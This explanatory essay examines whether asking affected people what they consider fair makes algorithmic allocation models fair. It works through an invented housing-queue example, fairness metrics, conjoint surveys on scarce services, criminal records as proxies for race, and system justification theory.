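# Perceived fairness and fair outcomes: why asking affected people does not guarantee an equitable model

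## What it means to ask people whether a model is fair

Public agencies and companies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, bail or housing. Such a model turns facts about a person into a score or a recommendation. Developers increasingly ask people what they consider fair before building a model, and use the answers in its design. Critics doubt that this is enough to make the model fair.

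Suppose a city has 70 vacant subsidised flats and 200 homeless applicants, and the housing office wants a model to rank the applicants. The office first surveys them on whether the ranking should count months on the street, illness, children, age, or a criminal record. It then builds the model that most of them prefer, and the mayor announces that the applicants have made it fair.

Housing shortages like the one in this invented city are common. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros et al., 2025) describes Los Angeles, where more than 75,000 people were homeless in January 2024 and the housing system had 22,266 permanent units, most of them occupied. Agencies there for years ranked people with a 35-question vulnerability survey that its creators never meant for matching people to homes. White clients tended to score as more vulnerable than other clients,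 and the housing authority has since stopped using the score to rank people.

### Perceived fairness and outcome fairness

The mayor's announcement treats perceived fairness and outcome fairness as the same thing. Perceived fairness is what people judge to be fair when asked, or what their choices reveal. Outcome fairness is whether benefits, burdens and errors in fact fall justly on people, whatever anyone thinks. The mayor's evidence is of perceived fairness and comes from the affected people, meaning those waiting for a flat, about whom the system decides. The general public, housing officials and data scientists may also have views, but the system does not make decisions about them.

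Say that 100 of the applicants live in the north of the city and 100 in the south, with the same needs and the same histories of homelessness. Nearly everyone in the survey wants the flats to go to whoever has waited longest. But outreach workers register people in the north within a week and take a year to reach those in the south, so 60 of the 70 flats go to applicants in the north. Applicants see only their registration date and their place in the queue. They call the rule fair, although its result is unfair by any standard that requires equal chances for people with equal need.

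Suppose the office corrects the dates and each district gets 35 flats, but its letters give no reasons and a false rumour spreads that officials favour their friends. Most applicants call the system unfair, even though the flats have gone where they should. Their complaint may still be partly right. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) separates the fairness of a distribution from the fairness of the procedure, of the information people receive and of the way the system treats them personally. The letters give too little information, which is a real fault, but a different one from giving flats to the wrong people.

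Philosophers of law also distinguish between perceived and actual fairness. One argument for fair trials is that defendants who feel unfairly treated become less likely to obey the law later. *Why Care About Fair Legal Procedures* (Blog of the APA, 2024) points out that this might only be an argument for trials that *seem* fair, and research by Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raises the possibility that how fair a procedure seems can differ from how fair it is.

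Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, respond to the gap by arguing that a fair system must both pass a formal check and satisfy the people subject to its decisions. On that view, the mayor has met only one of the two requirements. But a formal check requires a formula for fairness, and there are many to choose from.

### Two statistical tests of fairness

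The 200 applicants can also be divided into two ethnic groups of 100. Group A has 50 people in urgent need, meaning that they will come to serious harm without a home, and group B has 25. Demographic parity requires a model to select members of each group at the same rate. Equal error rates require the model to overlook the same share of the people in urgent need in each group (the false negative rate) and to select the same share of the people not in urgent need in each group (the false positive rate). The table compares two models, each of which fills all 70 flats.

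| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| In urgent need | 50 | 25 |
| **Model 1: equal error rates** | | |
| Selected | 44 | 26 |
| Urgent cases overlooked | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Non-urgent cases selected | 4 of 50 (8%) | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| **Model 2: demographic parity** | | |
| Selected | 35 | 35 |
| Urgent cases overlooked | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
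| Non-urgent cases selected | 3 of 50 (6%) | 12 of 75 (16%) |

If a share p of a group is in urgent need, and the model misses a share m of those people and selects a share w of the rest, then the group's selection rate is p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × w. Two groups with the same m and w but different p therefore differ in selection rate by the gap in p times (1 − m − w). For Model 1, this difference is 0.25 × 0.72, or 18 percentage points. It is zero only when the groups have equal need or when the model, like a lottery, selects people in urgent need at the same rate as others.

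A model can pass both tests without producing fair outcomes. One that turns everyone away passes both, because it selects nobody in each group and overlooks every urgent case in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints (you treated me worse than her) from non-comparative ones (you treated me badly), and tests that compare groups can detect only the comparative kind. The row for urgent need is also less reliable than it looks, because somebody has to measure need. If the city took its figures from a survey like the one in Los Angeles, on which White clients scored higher, the measured error rates could be equal even though the model overlooked Black applicants in real need.

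*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) cites a 2018 report by the Los Angeles housing authority which found that Black people made up 9 per cent of the county's population and 40 per cent of its homeless population. Such differences in need between groups can reflect background injustice, meaning unjust conditions that exist before anyone builds a model and that shape both its data and people's judgements about it.

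In practice, officials have to choose between tests of fairness. Johnston and colleagues showed 13 Los Angeles policymakers two simulated policies, one that equalised the rates at which racial groups received supportive housing and one that equalised the rates at which they left homelessness. Equal allocation had not led to equal outcomes there. A committee of the housing authority had found that Black clients received supportive housing at equal or higher rates than other groups but returned to homelessness at much higher rates. The policymakers disagreed. One was more comfortable with equal allocation because past discrimination might distort a model's predictions of who would do well, while another objected that not everybody needs supportive housing. Other measures are possible too. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) sets out measures for different stages of the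 housing process, with proofs that some of them are incompatible.

### Why researchers turned to surveys

Conflicts of this sort are the main reason computer scientists began asking people what they considered fair in the late 2010s. In 2016 journalists drew attention to racial disparities in COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2017 two groups of researchers proved that several attractive definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, and a review the following year covered more than 20 definitions. Developers therefore had to choose among definitions, and mathematics alone could not determine which to use. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, proposed to find out which definition best matched the views of ordinary people in a given setting.

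By early 2021, Starke and colleagues could review 39 studies of how people perceive the fairness of algorithmic decisions. Of these, at least 23 took place in the United States and 11 concerned criminal justice.

### How researchers collect judgements

The simplest method is to ask people to rate features, the facts that go into a model. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses, from current charges to school grades and friends' arrests. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that it was fair to use each one in bail decisions. Most of them judged half of the ten unfair to use. The housing office's survey in the invented city uses this method.

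Asking people to rate a model's features, such as age or illness, does not reveal whether they object to the model's purpose. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) describes a study in which researchers explained a county's housing algorithm to people who had been homeless and to frontline workers. Participants questioned both the data and the algorithm's aim. One formerly unhoused participant thought the county was giving priority to "people that are causing problems for others in society" over people who were suffering quietly.

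Researchers can also ask respondents to choose between two people. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom*, gave each of 747 online workers ten such choices. One was whether to give a small tuition stipend to a 20-year-old doctor with a record of non-violent crime or a 70-year-old nurse with a record of violent crime. Because the attributes vary from pair to pair, the researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice without asking respondents to name their principles, which may differ from their choices. On dating sites, for example, Hannan and colleagues note that people tend to report no racial preferences and then choose partners as if they had strong ones.

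Other studies asked people to judge whole models. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 participants to imagine a hospital's cancer detector. In one question, a model trained only on patients of one race is right 88 per cent of the time and a model trained only on the other race 78 per cent. Participants then rated three combined systems: one with 88 per cent accuracy for both races, one with 83 per cent for both, and one that kept the gap between 88 and 78. Srivastava and colleagues showed people two algorithms' predictions for the same ten individuals, together with the true outcomes, and asked them to pick the more discriminatory algorithm. After at most 20 such choices, software estimated which mathematical definition of fairness best matched the person's choices.

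All these methods record the opinion a person has at the time, whereas a deliberating panel gives people time to form one. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, convened about 20 Brussels residents for three eight-hour sessions on an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. The residents heard from experts, then ranked types of household and the values the system should respect. The process was slow and expensive, and many participants dropped out. Pop Stefanija and Heyman also criticise their own design for leaving no room to ask whether an AI system should do the rationing at all.

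Who is asked matters as much as how they are asked. The Brussels residents would have to live with the rationing, but most respondents in the bail surveys will never face a bail decision. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) put the bail question to 329 Americans. Under 15 per cent had ever attended a bail hearing, and ratings varied with that kind of personal experience and with political leaning. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States deliberated about rules for decision-making algorithms in housing and other fields. The poll consulted the public, so its results should not be read as the views of housing applicants.

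### Definition, evidence or authority

Suppose the office has used a good method to get answers from the right people. It might then adopt a participatory fairness criterion, which counts a model as fair when the people consulted judge it fair, or when it follows their stated preferences about fairness. The sufficiency claim is that meeting such a criterion is enough to make a model fair. Its meaning depends on whether people's judgements are treated as the definition of fairness, as evidence of it, or as an authority on it.

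People's judgements can serve as the definition of fairness. The sufficiency claim then means that a model is fair if the affected people judge it fair, because being fair consists in their judging it so. Some survey researchers lean towards this view when they treat the formula people hold as the right one. The claim is hard to refute in this form because the applicants cannot be wrong about fairness, but it implies that a model can become unfair when only people's information changes. On this view, the queue that sent 60 flats north was fair until somebody published the registration dates, and then became unfair although no flat had changed hands. A defender can reply that only informed judgements count, but must then decide what people need to know and what to do when informed people disagree. In *Explaining Models* (2019), a study of how explanations affect fairness judgements, close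 to one third of participants considered the use of race neutral or fair.

People's judgements can instead be treated as fallible evidence of fairness that does not depend on those judgements. The sufficiency claim is then that if the affected people judge a model fair, their judgement alone is enough reason to conclude that it is. Whether this is true depends on how reliable their judgements are. If half of 200 proposed models are fair, and applicants approve 90 of the 100 fair ones and 60 of the 100 unfair ones, then 90 of the 150 models they approve are fair. Their approval therefore raises the probability that a model is fair from 50 to only 60 per cent.

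Affected people can provide good evidence about whether a model is fair, but there are also reasons to doubt their judgments. The unhoused participants in the county study could give real examples of misleading records, which a data scientist might never have noticed. But Lindermayr and colleagues suggest that people judge a system by an often incomplete or mistaken understanding of how it works. In the 2018 bail survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues traced most disagreement about fairness to disagreement about the features, such as whether a given fact about a defendant causes reoffending. Some of these questions are factual, and a survey cannot settle them. Psychologists who study system justification, the tendency to see existing social arrangements as fair, also say that disadvantaged people sometimes defend arrangements that harm them.

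Finally, judgements can carry authority. The applicants then have a right to decide, even if they decide badly, much as an elected government has the right to pass foolish laws. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* offers one motive for this view. It argues that calling an algorithm biased often means making moral demands on other people, and that such demands need a justification addressed to the public. People dispute how far the comparison with governments holds. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) examines the main philosophical accounts of what entitles a state to rule, including consent and democratic authorisation, and concludes that they are poorly suited to determining when automated decision systems are legitimate.

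Even if the comparison holds, the sufficiency claim changes its meaning. Authority directly supports only the claim that the city is entitled to use a model if the affected people approve it by a proper procedure. Suppose 150 of the 200 applicants vote, after honest debate, to put anyone with a criminal record last. The office may have the right, perhaps even a duty, to follow the vote. Concluding that the ranking is fair to the other 50 requires the further premise that a rule is fair whenever the people entitled to choose it have chosen it.

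## A survey on who should get scarce services, and the argument drawn from it

Three quarters of the applicants in the invented city voted to put people with criminal records last. When Hannan and colleagues asked Americans who should get scarce services, respondents leaned the same way. The researchers concluded that perceptions of fairness are no "solution for creating fair, just, or equitable models", which amounts to denying the sufficiency claim. They did not take the respondents' preference as a reason to build such a rule into a model.

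### Ten choices between two people

The survey's 747 respondents worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose between imaginary people described by eight attributes, including age, race, occupation, upbringing, political party and criminal record. The survey set each attribute's value at random.

The survey covered two social services (housing and tuition aid) and two medical ones (life-saving care and pain relief), and each respondent made all ten choices about the same service. Some respondents were asked what was fair, while others were asked who should get the service, with no mention of fairness. Another change in phrasing brought the number of versions to 16, with about 47 respondents for each.

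Researchers call this design a conjoint experiment. It spread from marketing to the social sciences, and about 14,000 surveys a year use it, according to *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026). Its strength is that the descriptions are random. Among real applicants for housing, people with criminal records may also be poorer, younger or sicker than others, and an official who turns them down may be reacting to any of these things. In the survey, a person with a record is as likely as anyone else to be 70 years old or a doctor. If respondents still choose people with records less often, they must be reacting to the record or to something they infer from it.

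The basic measure is the marginal mean, which is how often respondents choose people with a given attribute value, averaged over all the other attributes. If 3,000 of the imaginary people have a record of violent crime and respondents choose 1,050 of them, the marginal mean for that value is 0.35. Respondents must choose exactly one person from each pair, so the average over everybody is 0.5, and a value that makes no difference also has a marginal mean of 0.5. Subtracting one marginal mean from another gives the effect of changing the attribute. If people without a record have a marginal mean of 0.60, a violent record lowers a person's chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points.

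These effects can mislead when researchers compare groups of respondents, as Hannan and colleagues did with Democrats and Republicans. The invented figures below show how.

| Share of people chosen | No record | Non-violent record | Violent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Republican respondents | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| By Democratic respondents | 55% | 50% | 45% |

Republicans and Democrats both choose people with a non-violent record exactly half the time, but which party looks harsher towards them depends on the comparison group. Republicans choose them 10 points less often than people with no record, and Democrats 5 points less often, so Republicans look harsher. But Republicans also choose them 10 points more often than people with a violent record, compared with 5 points for Democrats, which makes Republicans look kinder. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences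 in Conjoint Experiments*, found this problem in published studies and recommended comparing marginal means instead.

### What the respondents favoured

Respondents largely ignored race. Clayton and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the wish to look good has little effect on answers to conjoint questions, which suggests that respondents were not hiding their preferences. Noise is a more serious worry. When Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies in political science, people who saw the same pair twice within moments made the same choice only about 75 per cent of the time.

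That figure gives a rough estimate of how much mistaken answers can shrink the differences measured in a conjoint survey. If each answer has the same independent chance t of being a mistake, two answers to the same question agree with probability t² + (1 − t)², which is 0.75 when t is about 0.15. Mistakes at that rate multiply every difference between marginal means by 1 − 2t, or about 0.7. A true racial gap of 5 points would appear as 3.5, which a small survey could miss. Real mistakes may not be this uniform, and Clayton and colleagues warn that correcting for them sometimes weakens a result or reverses its sign.

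Unlike race, a criminal record consistently counted against people. This result is an average, which reflects how strongly respondents feel as well as how many hold each view, so it may not be the majority view. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents always choose the sicker person and, when both are equally sick, prefer the one with a record. The other 40 care only about the record and always choose the person without one. Half of the pairs are equally sick. In pairs where just one person has a record, the 60 choose that person three quarters of the time and the 40 never do, which averages 45 per cent. The survey would show a penalty for having a record even though most respondents lean the other way. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the standard conjoint average can point in the opposite direction from what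 most people prefer. A developer who builds a rule from such averages may not be following the majority.

Respondents also favoured members of their own political party. This is a problem for the sufficiency claim, because few people would defend giving out housing or medicine by party. It also makes the result depend on who answers. Suppose members of each party chose their own side in 60 per cent of pairs containing one Democrat and one Republican. A sample of 60 per cent Democrats and 40 per cent Republicans would then favour the Democrat in 52 per cent of those pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and a sample with the proportions reversed would favour the Republican by the same margin.

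Other preferences changed with the service. Respondents thought it fair to consider a person's upbringing when allocating affordable housing, but not when allocating a COVID medication. They were more likely to give palliative care to old people than to young people, but less likely to give old people life-saving resources. Hannan and colleagues had expected the first difference but not the second. No single theory of perceived fairness fitted all the answers, so a developer could not infer a general principle from people's answers about one service and apply it to another.

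Asking what was fair, rather than who should get the service, rarely changed the answers. People's choices may already express their sense of fairness, which would support inferring perceived fairness from choices. Or the word "fair" may not prompt people to set their ordinary preferences aside. The results are consistent with both explanations. Either way, a developer cannot expect to filter out party loyalty just by telling people to be fair.

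### The argument

The case against relying on these answers centres on the criminal record. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. In the United States, criminal records go along with race, and unjust institutions are part of the reason.
2. A rule that counts a record against people therefore carries that injustice into a new decision, even if the rule never mentions race.
3. People may judge such a rule fair all the same, as the survey's respondents did.
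4. Asking the affected people need not remove the problem, because system justification theory says that disadvantaged people sometimes defend arrangements that harm them.
5. So developers cannot rely on perceptions of fairness alone. They have to combine them with social theory about each attribute, meaning an account of why some people have it and others do not.

The first three steps alone give a counterexample to the claim that a model is fair whenever the people consulted judge it fair. The step about system justification is a reply to the objection that the researchers asked the wrong people.

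The argument works against only some versions of the sufficiency claim, and best against the view that people's approval is good enough *evidence* that a model is fair. Anyone who thinks that fairness *consists* in people's judgements will deny that a rule people approve can involve any injustice. And if people have the *authority* to choose the rule, one can accept every step of the argument and still say that the city should follow the vote.

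Solid evidence links criminal records to race. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) reports large racial disparities at several stages of the American justice system, including arrest, detention before trial, and sentencing. According to *Tobacco use among non-elderly adults with and without criminal justice involvement*, which uses health survey data from 2008 to 2016, Black adults made up 21.0 per cent of those who reported an arrest, probation or parole in the past year and 11.9 per cent of those who did not. Combined with the survey's population estimates, these shares imply that about 7.7 per cent of Black adults and 3.9 per cent of White adults had such contact in a given year. Not every arrest leads to a conviction, so the figures for criminal records could differ.

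The disparity alone does not show that unjust institutions produced it. Columbia Justice Lab's *NASEM Report* (2023), which introduces the National Academies study, places racial inequalities in both crime and criminal justice in the social context of a legacy of racial exclusion and structural inequality. This supports the first step of the argument, but it is also consistent with some of the gap in records coming from differences in offending, a point that a defender of record-based rules could use.

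### How a record can stand in for race

A criminal record is a proxy attribute if it correlates with membership of a group without naming the group. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each need places in a housing programme, and everyone's need is equal. Thirty per cent of group A and 15 per cent of group B have a criminal record. The programme has 1,000 places and allocates them by lottery among the people without a record.

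| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with a record | 300 | 150 |
| People in the draw | 700 | 850 |
| Expected places | about 452 | about 548 |

There are 1,550 people in the draw, so group A can expect 1,000 × 700/1,550, or about 452, places. A draw among all 2,000 people would give each group about 500. More generally, if shares a and b of two equally large groups have records, the gap between the groups is (a − b)/(2 − a − b) of all the places, here 0.15/1.55, or 9.7 per cent. Need cannot explain the gap, because it is the same for everyone.

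The programme does not use anyone's group to allocate places, so deleting the group from its files would change nothing. It does not use anyone's opinion either, so group A gets about 452 places and group B about 548 whether all 2,000 people approve of the rule or all object. Approval could still matter morally, for instance if it gave the programme the right to use the rule, but it cannot close the gap between the groups.

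Respondents could not have seen this effect in the survey. Randomising the descriptions let researchers isolate the effect of a record, but it also meant that the Black people described were no more likely than the White people described to have one. A respondent who penalised records and ignored race would therefore have treated the races alike in the survey. The same preference produces a racial gap only when somebody applies it to a real population, in which race and records are correlated.

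### Fairness in a world that is already unjust

The idea that a reasonable-looking standard of fairness can fail in an unjust world goes back, in this argument, to Herington's *Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World* (2020). Herington examined statistical tests and did not discuss opinion surveys. He sorted the popular tests into three families:

- *Unconditional independence*: the decision does not vary statistically with a person's group. Demographic parity is a test of this kind.
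- *Target-conditional independence*: among people with the same true outcome, the decision does not vary with group. Equal error rates are a test of this kind.
- *Classification-conditional independence*: among people who received the same decision, the true outcome is equally common in each group.

He argued that each family makes hidden assumptions about causes, and that those assumptions fail when the model leaves out historical injustice or continuing oppression.

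In the housing draw, for example, suppose the programme defines success as still having the home after a year, and landlords evict everybody with a criminal record within that year and nobody else. The draw then leaves out about 35 per cent of the potential successes in each group and never selects anyone who would fail. The rule therefore passes the test of target-conditional independence, even though group A gets 97 fewer places. It passes because the definition of success depends on whom landlords evict.

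Three years earlier, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) had made the related observation that a statistical inference about a minority may work only because of what the White majority does or fails to do, and could become unreliable if the majority's behaviour changed. If the landlords stopped evicting people, a record would no longer predict who keeps a home.

Demographic parity detects the gap between 452 and 548. But Herington points out that a perfectly accurate cancer test would also fail this criterion if skin lesions were more often malignant in women than in men. He proposes asking instead how a decision affects the distribution of things that matter, such as income, opportunity or status, an approach he calls distributive fairness. The direction of a disparity then matters. If an algorithm that estimates old people's need for health support gives different average scores to Black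 and White people, Herington would ask which group it favours and whether the result makes the races more or less equal overall. On this view, giving 97 extra places to a group that had long gone without housing could be fair, while giving it 97 fewer would worsen an existing injustice.

People who accept Herington's criticism can still disagree about what a fair housing rule would be, because the principles of distributive fairness are not settled. Herington considers one that allows inequality as long as the worst-off do as well as possible, and notes that it may be wrong for goods such as access to voting, which seem to call for strict equality.

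Hannan and colleagues extend the criticism of formulas to people's opinions. A rule that survey respondents endorse, like a mathematical test, can look fair merely because it ignores where a disparity came from. This extension is reasonable, but people, unlike formulas, can know about history and take it into account, though whether they do so is an empirical question.

### Judgements that are already in the data

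Hannan and colleagues also point out that training data already contain judgments about who "should" get a service. A developer who trains a housing model on past decisions needs a label for each earlier applicant, usually whether that person received a home. The label reflects a caseworker's view of who deserved one. If caseworkers often turned down people with records, the model will learn to do the same, even if nobody programs it to and no survey takes place.

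Suppose the office trains such a model, then surveys the public and finds that respondents also want to put people with criminal records last. If caseworkers and respondents took their views of criminal records from the same society, the survey may only repeat what was already in the data, so the agreement may not confirm that the model is fair. Disagreement would be more informative, because it would give the office a reason to look at how the caseworkers had decided.

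The argument depends on what the model is trained to predict. A model that predicts a medical outcome, such as who will die without a drug, does not learn directly from anyone's opinion of who should receive it, but people still decide which outcome to predict and whose cases to record. Hannan and colleagues did not train a model on past decisions or on their respondents' answers, so their study does not measure how large either effect would be.

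### What a defender of criminal-record rules would reply

People who want housing officials to consider criminal records have a serious case. They can argue that a record, unlike race, reflects something a person did, and that the draw treats individuals equally. Everyone without a record has a 64.5 per cent chance of a place in either group, and everyone with a record has none. Nearly every useful rule affects groups differently, as the cancer test does, so a gap in places between groups A and B does not by itself prove injustice.

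Neighbours' safety, which some defenders of the penalty will also cite, is a reason to consider certain criminal records for certain kinds of housing. It is a poor reason to deny someone pain relief, so it cannot justify the penalty in every service the survey covered. Defenders who think people with records deserve less can justify the penalty in every service, but they have to explain why a court's sentence was not punishment enough.

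The strength of the reply depends on why the groups' records differ. Suppose that 400 people in each group have committed an offence, and that police catch 300 of them in group A and 150 in group B. The draw then excludes 300 of the 400 offenders in group A, but only 150 of the 400 in group B. If the rule is meant to hold people responsible for what they did, it fails by its own standard. Suppose instead that 300 people in group A and 150 in group B committed offences, and that police caught them all, so the records match what people did. A critic then has to argue that unjust conditions led more people in group A to offend, and that they should therefore lose less for offending. Many people who would object to unequal policing would not accept that argument.

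The real situation is probably a mix of both. The National Academies found that the United States lacks consistent and reliable data on race and criminal justice, so it is hard to say how much of each is present.

Removing records from the decision also has risks. Officials who cannot see records might use race to guess who has one, which would harm the 700 people in group A who have none. An argument against using records in a model therefore does not necessarily justify ignoring them everywhere.

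### What social theory would have to supply

The dispute with the defender is largely about causes, which is why Hannan and colleagues want social theory alongside people's judgements. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues more specifically that anyone who wants to correct an injustice needs to know its causes and what a proposed change would do. In the housing example, if the gap in records comes from unequal policing, the programme could stop counting offences that police enforce unevenly. If people lose their homes because landlords evict them over their records, letting them into the draw will achieve little unless somebody also restrains the landlords.

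Such an account involves judgement as well as fact. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* acknowledges that researchers have to decide which parts of a social situation matter and which simplifications are reasonable. A critic of Hannan and colleagues can therefore ask why the theorist's judgement should count for more than the respondents'. Theorists also grew up under unjust conditions, and few of them have applied for subsidised housing. One advantage of their theory over a bare preference is that other people can check its factual claims. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine people's judgements with other tests.

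A simpler remedy would be to tell respondents about the background injustice and then ask them again. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that tried this. Some participants read that algorithms operate in a context of systemic injustice, and others first considered how fair the field in question was. Neither step significantly affected their views of any type of algorithm. Longer discussion might do more, but the result suggests that a paragraph of history at the top of a survey will not fix the problem.

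### The step about affected people

The survey does not test the claim that affected people might approve a rule that harms them. Its respondents were 76 per cent White, and only about 180 were of other races. Hannan and colleagues did not select them for needing housing or care or for having criminal records, and describe the sample as unrepresentative of American adults. The choices were also hypothetical, and respondents had to choose one person even if they thought a lottery would be fairer. The survey shows that a mostly White group of online workers counted criminal records against strangers in these scenarios. The researchers inferred from system justification theory that people harmed by such a rule might approve it, and psychologists disagree about how often disadvantaged people behave as the theory describes.

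However, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* reports that, in the experiment on systemic injustice, people in groups at particular risk were more likely to support algorithms that counter historical harms. If that holds for housing, asking affected people would reduce the problem, though it might not remove it. The argument requires only that asking them *might* leave the problem in place, but a city deciding whether to consult its applicants needs to know how likely that is.

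If most of group A approved the rule on criminal records, the reason might not be system justification. A draw among all 2,000 people would give everyone a 50 per cent chance of a place. Excluding people with records raises that chance to 64.5 per cent for the 700 members of group A who have none, and lowers it to zero for the other 300. Seven in ten members of the disadvantaged group therefore gain from the rule and could vote for it out of self-interest, even though it leaves the group as a whole with fewer places. To find out whether disadvantaged people defend a rule that works against their own interests, researchers would have to ask the 300 it excludes.

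## What system justification theory says, and what large surveys found

The housing draw excludes 300 members of group A because they have criminal records, and system justification theory predicts that some of them would call the rule fair. The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed the theory in 1994 to explain why members of disadvantaged groups sometimes accept negative stereotypes of themselves and think better of the groups above them. Jost (2019) recounts in *A quarter century of system justification theory* how the theory has since grown to cover what people consider fair, legitimate and deserved.

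### Three motives that can conflict

According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves, their groups, and the social arrangements they live under. An applicant without a criminal record can do all three, because she can believe that the rule is fair and that she and people like her deserve their places in the draw. For an applicant with a record, these wishes conflict, because if the rule is fair, he and others like him deserve to be left out. He can keep his self-respect by deciding that the rule is unfair, or keep his faith in the rule by thinking less of himself.

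Jost expects self-respect and group loyalty to weaken disadvantaged people's faith in the system, by an amount that varies with the person and the situation. He does not claim that this faith is usually stronger than those two motives.

A more contested claim is that people *want* to see the system as fair. Jost took the idea partly from the Marxist notion of false consciousness, false beliefs that help to keep the believer oppressed. People could pick up such beliefs passively, from school or television. Jost argues that motivation also plays a part, because people weigh evidence selectively in the system's favour, make an effort to defend it and react defensively to criticism of it. This matters to a housing office that plans to inform applicants before asking their views, because better information should correct beliefs they picked up passively but may do little to change beliefs they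 are motivated to keep.

### What people gain and lose

Justifying a system may comfort people. In an experiment that Jost describes, participants who read rags-to-riches stories in which anyone who tries hard can succeed felt less distress and moral outrage than a control group. They were also less keen than the control group to give time or money to help disadvantaged people.

The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that comfort alone does not explain why people hold a belief. A man might feel better if he believed he was rich, but that does not make him believe it. Jost accepts the objection, and he and his colleagues have since traced system justification to underlying needs for certainty, safety and good relations with other people. These needs are easiest to see in someone who resists the system. A tenant who organises a protest does not know what will replace the present system, may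 lose her home, and may fall out with relatives who think she is making trouble.

System justification has also been linked to distress. Among gay men in Chile, those who justified the system more had more negative feelings about being gay, and those feelings went with anxiety and depression. Once the researcher adjusted for those feelings, system justification went with *less* anxiety and depression. The same belief may therefore both comfort and harm people, although this kind of survey cannot establish cause and effect.

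### Conditions that strengthen the motive

Jost lists 38 experiments, published between 2005 and 2017, in which criticizing or threatening the system made people defend it more. In a common design, some participants read that their country was in decline and others that it was doing well. Canadians who read about decline were more inclined to see women's existing representation in politics as desirable. If this effect is real, telling housing applicants that the system is unjust could make some of them defend it, at least at first. Jost expects criticism to be more effective in the long term.

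A list of published successes does not show how many attempts failed. In a related 2010 study, Jost and two colleagues reported that people were more open to environmental reforms when researchers presented the reforms as a way to preserve the existing system. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (2024) describes a large online replication that failed. The replicators suggest that running the study online may have contributed to the failure, partly because they could not measure petition signing as discreetly as the original researchers had.

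People also seem to accept unwelcome arrangements more readily when they think they can't escape them. The psychologist Kristin Laurin found that both Democrats and Republicans judged Donald Trump's election more favourably a week after his inauguration than a week before it. A housing office that consults applicants after its model is running might get more favourable answers than one that consults them before.

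Dependence and powerlessness are the conditions most relevant to homeless applicants. In *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) studied a nationally representative sample of American employees and found that those who depended more on their jobs financially saw their supervisors as more legitimate. Because this could have several explanations, the researchers also ran experiments in which they asked some participants to write about a time when they felt powerless and put others in a powerful frame of mind (reported by Krakovsky, 2015, for Stanford's business school).

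The participants then saw facts about inequality, for example that the richest 1 per cent of Americans owned as much as the bottom 90 per cent combined, or that working women earned 17 per cent less than men. For each fact they read two explanations, one that blamed the system and one that made the gap look acceptable, such as that women earned less because they chose to leave the workforce. Participants in the powerless group were more likely to choose the explanation that made the gap look acceptable. According to Jost, thinking about powerlessness also made people more accepting of racial disparities in criminal sentencing, even when they could have blamed discrimination.

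Sentencing is one way racial disparities enter criminal records, so this result bears directly on the housing rule. But the experiments changed how powerless people felt, not how much power they had. Krakovsky notes that people in weak positions who still *feel* powerful are likely to oppose the system. Recalling a bad memory for a few minutes is also a milder experience of powerlessness than waiting on the street for an office to decide one's case.

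Disadvantaged people do not accept every inequality. *Trust as a mechanism of system justification* describes a game in which players decide how much money to entrust to a partner. Players with lower incomes in the game trusted richer partners more than richer players trusted them, but only when the inequality seemed legitimate. The difference disappeared when players who should have had the better position ended up with the worse one. Applicants in the south of the invented city, whom outreach workers took a year to register, might react the same way if they found out about the dates. Reading about systemic injustice in general did not change people's views of algorithms in the experiment described earlier, but learning that they have personally been cheated may have a stronger effect.

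### Do disadvantaged people justify the system most?

In 2003 Jost and three colleagues explored the bolder idea that the people who suffer most under a social system would have the strongest need to justify it. Researchers now call this the status-legitimacy hypothesis, which predicts that disadvantaged people see the system as more legitimate than advantaged people do. The idea draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict, which people can reduce by changing one of those beliefs. For example, students who endure a brutal initiation into a fraternity may become its most devoted members because they need to believe that the suffering was worthwhile.

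The 2003 paper found some support in American opinion surveys. Some low-income and minority groups were more likely than others to trust the government, accept limits on criticism of it, or consider economic inequality legitimate and necessary.

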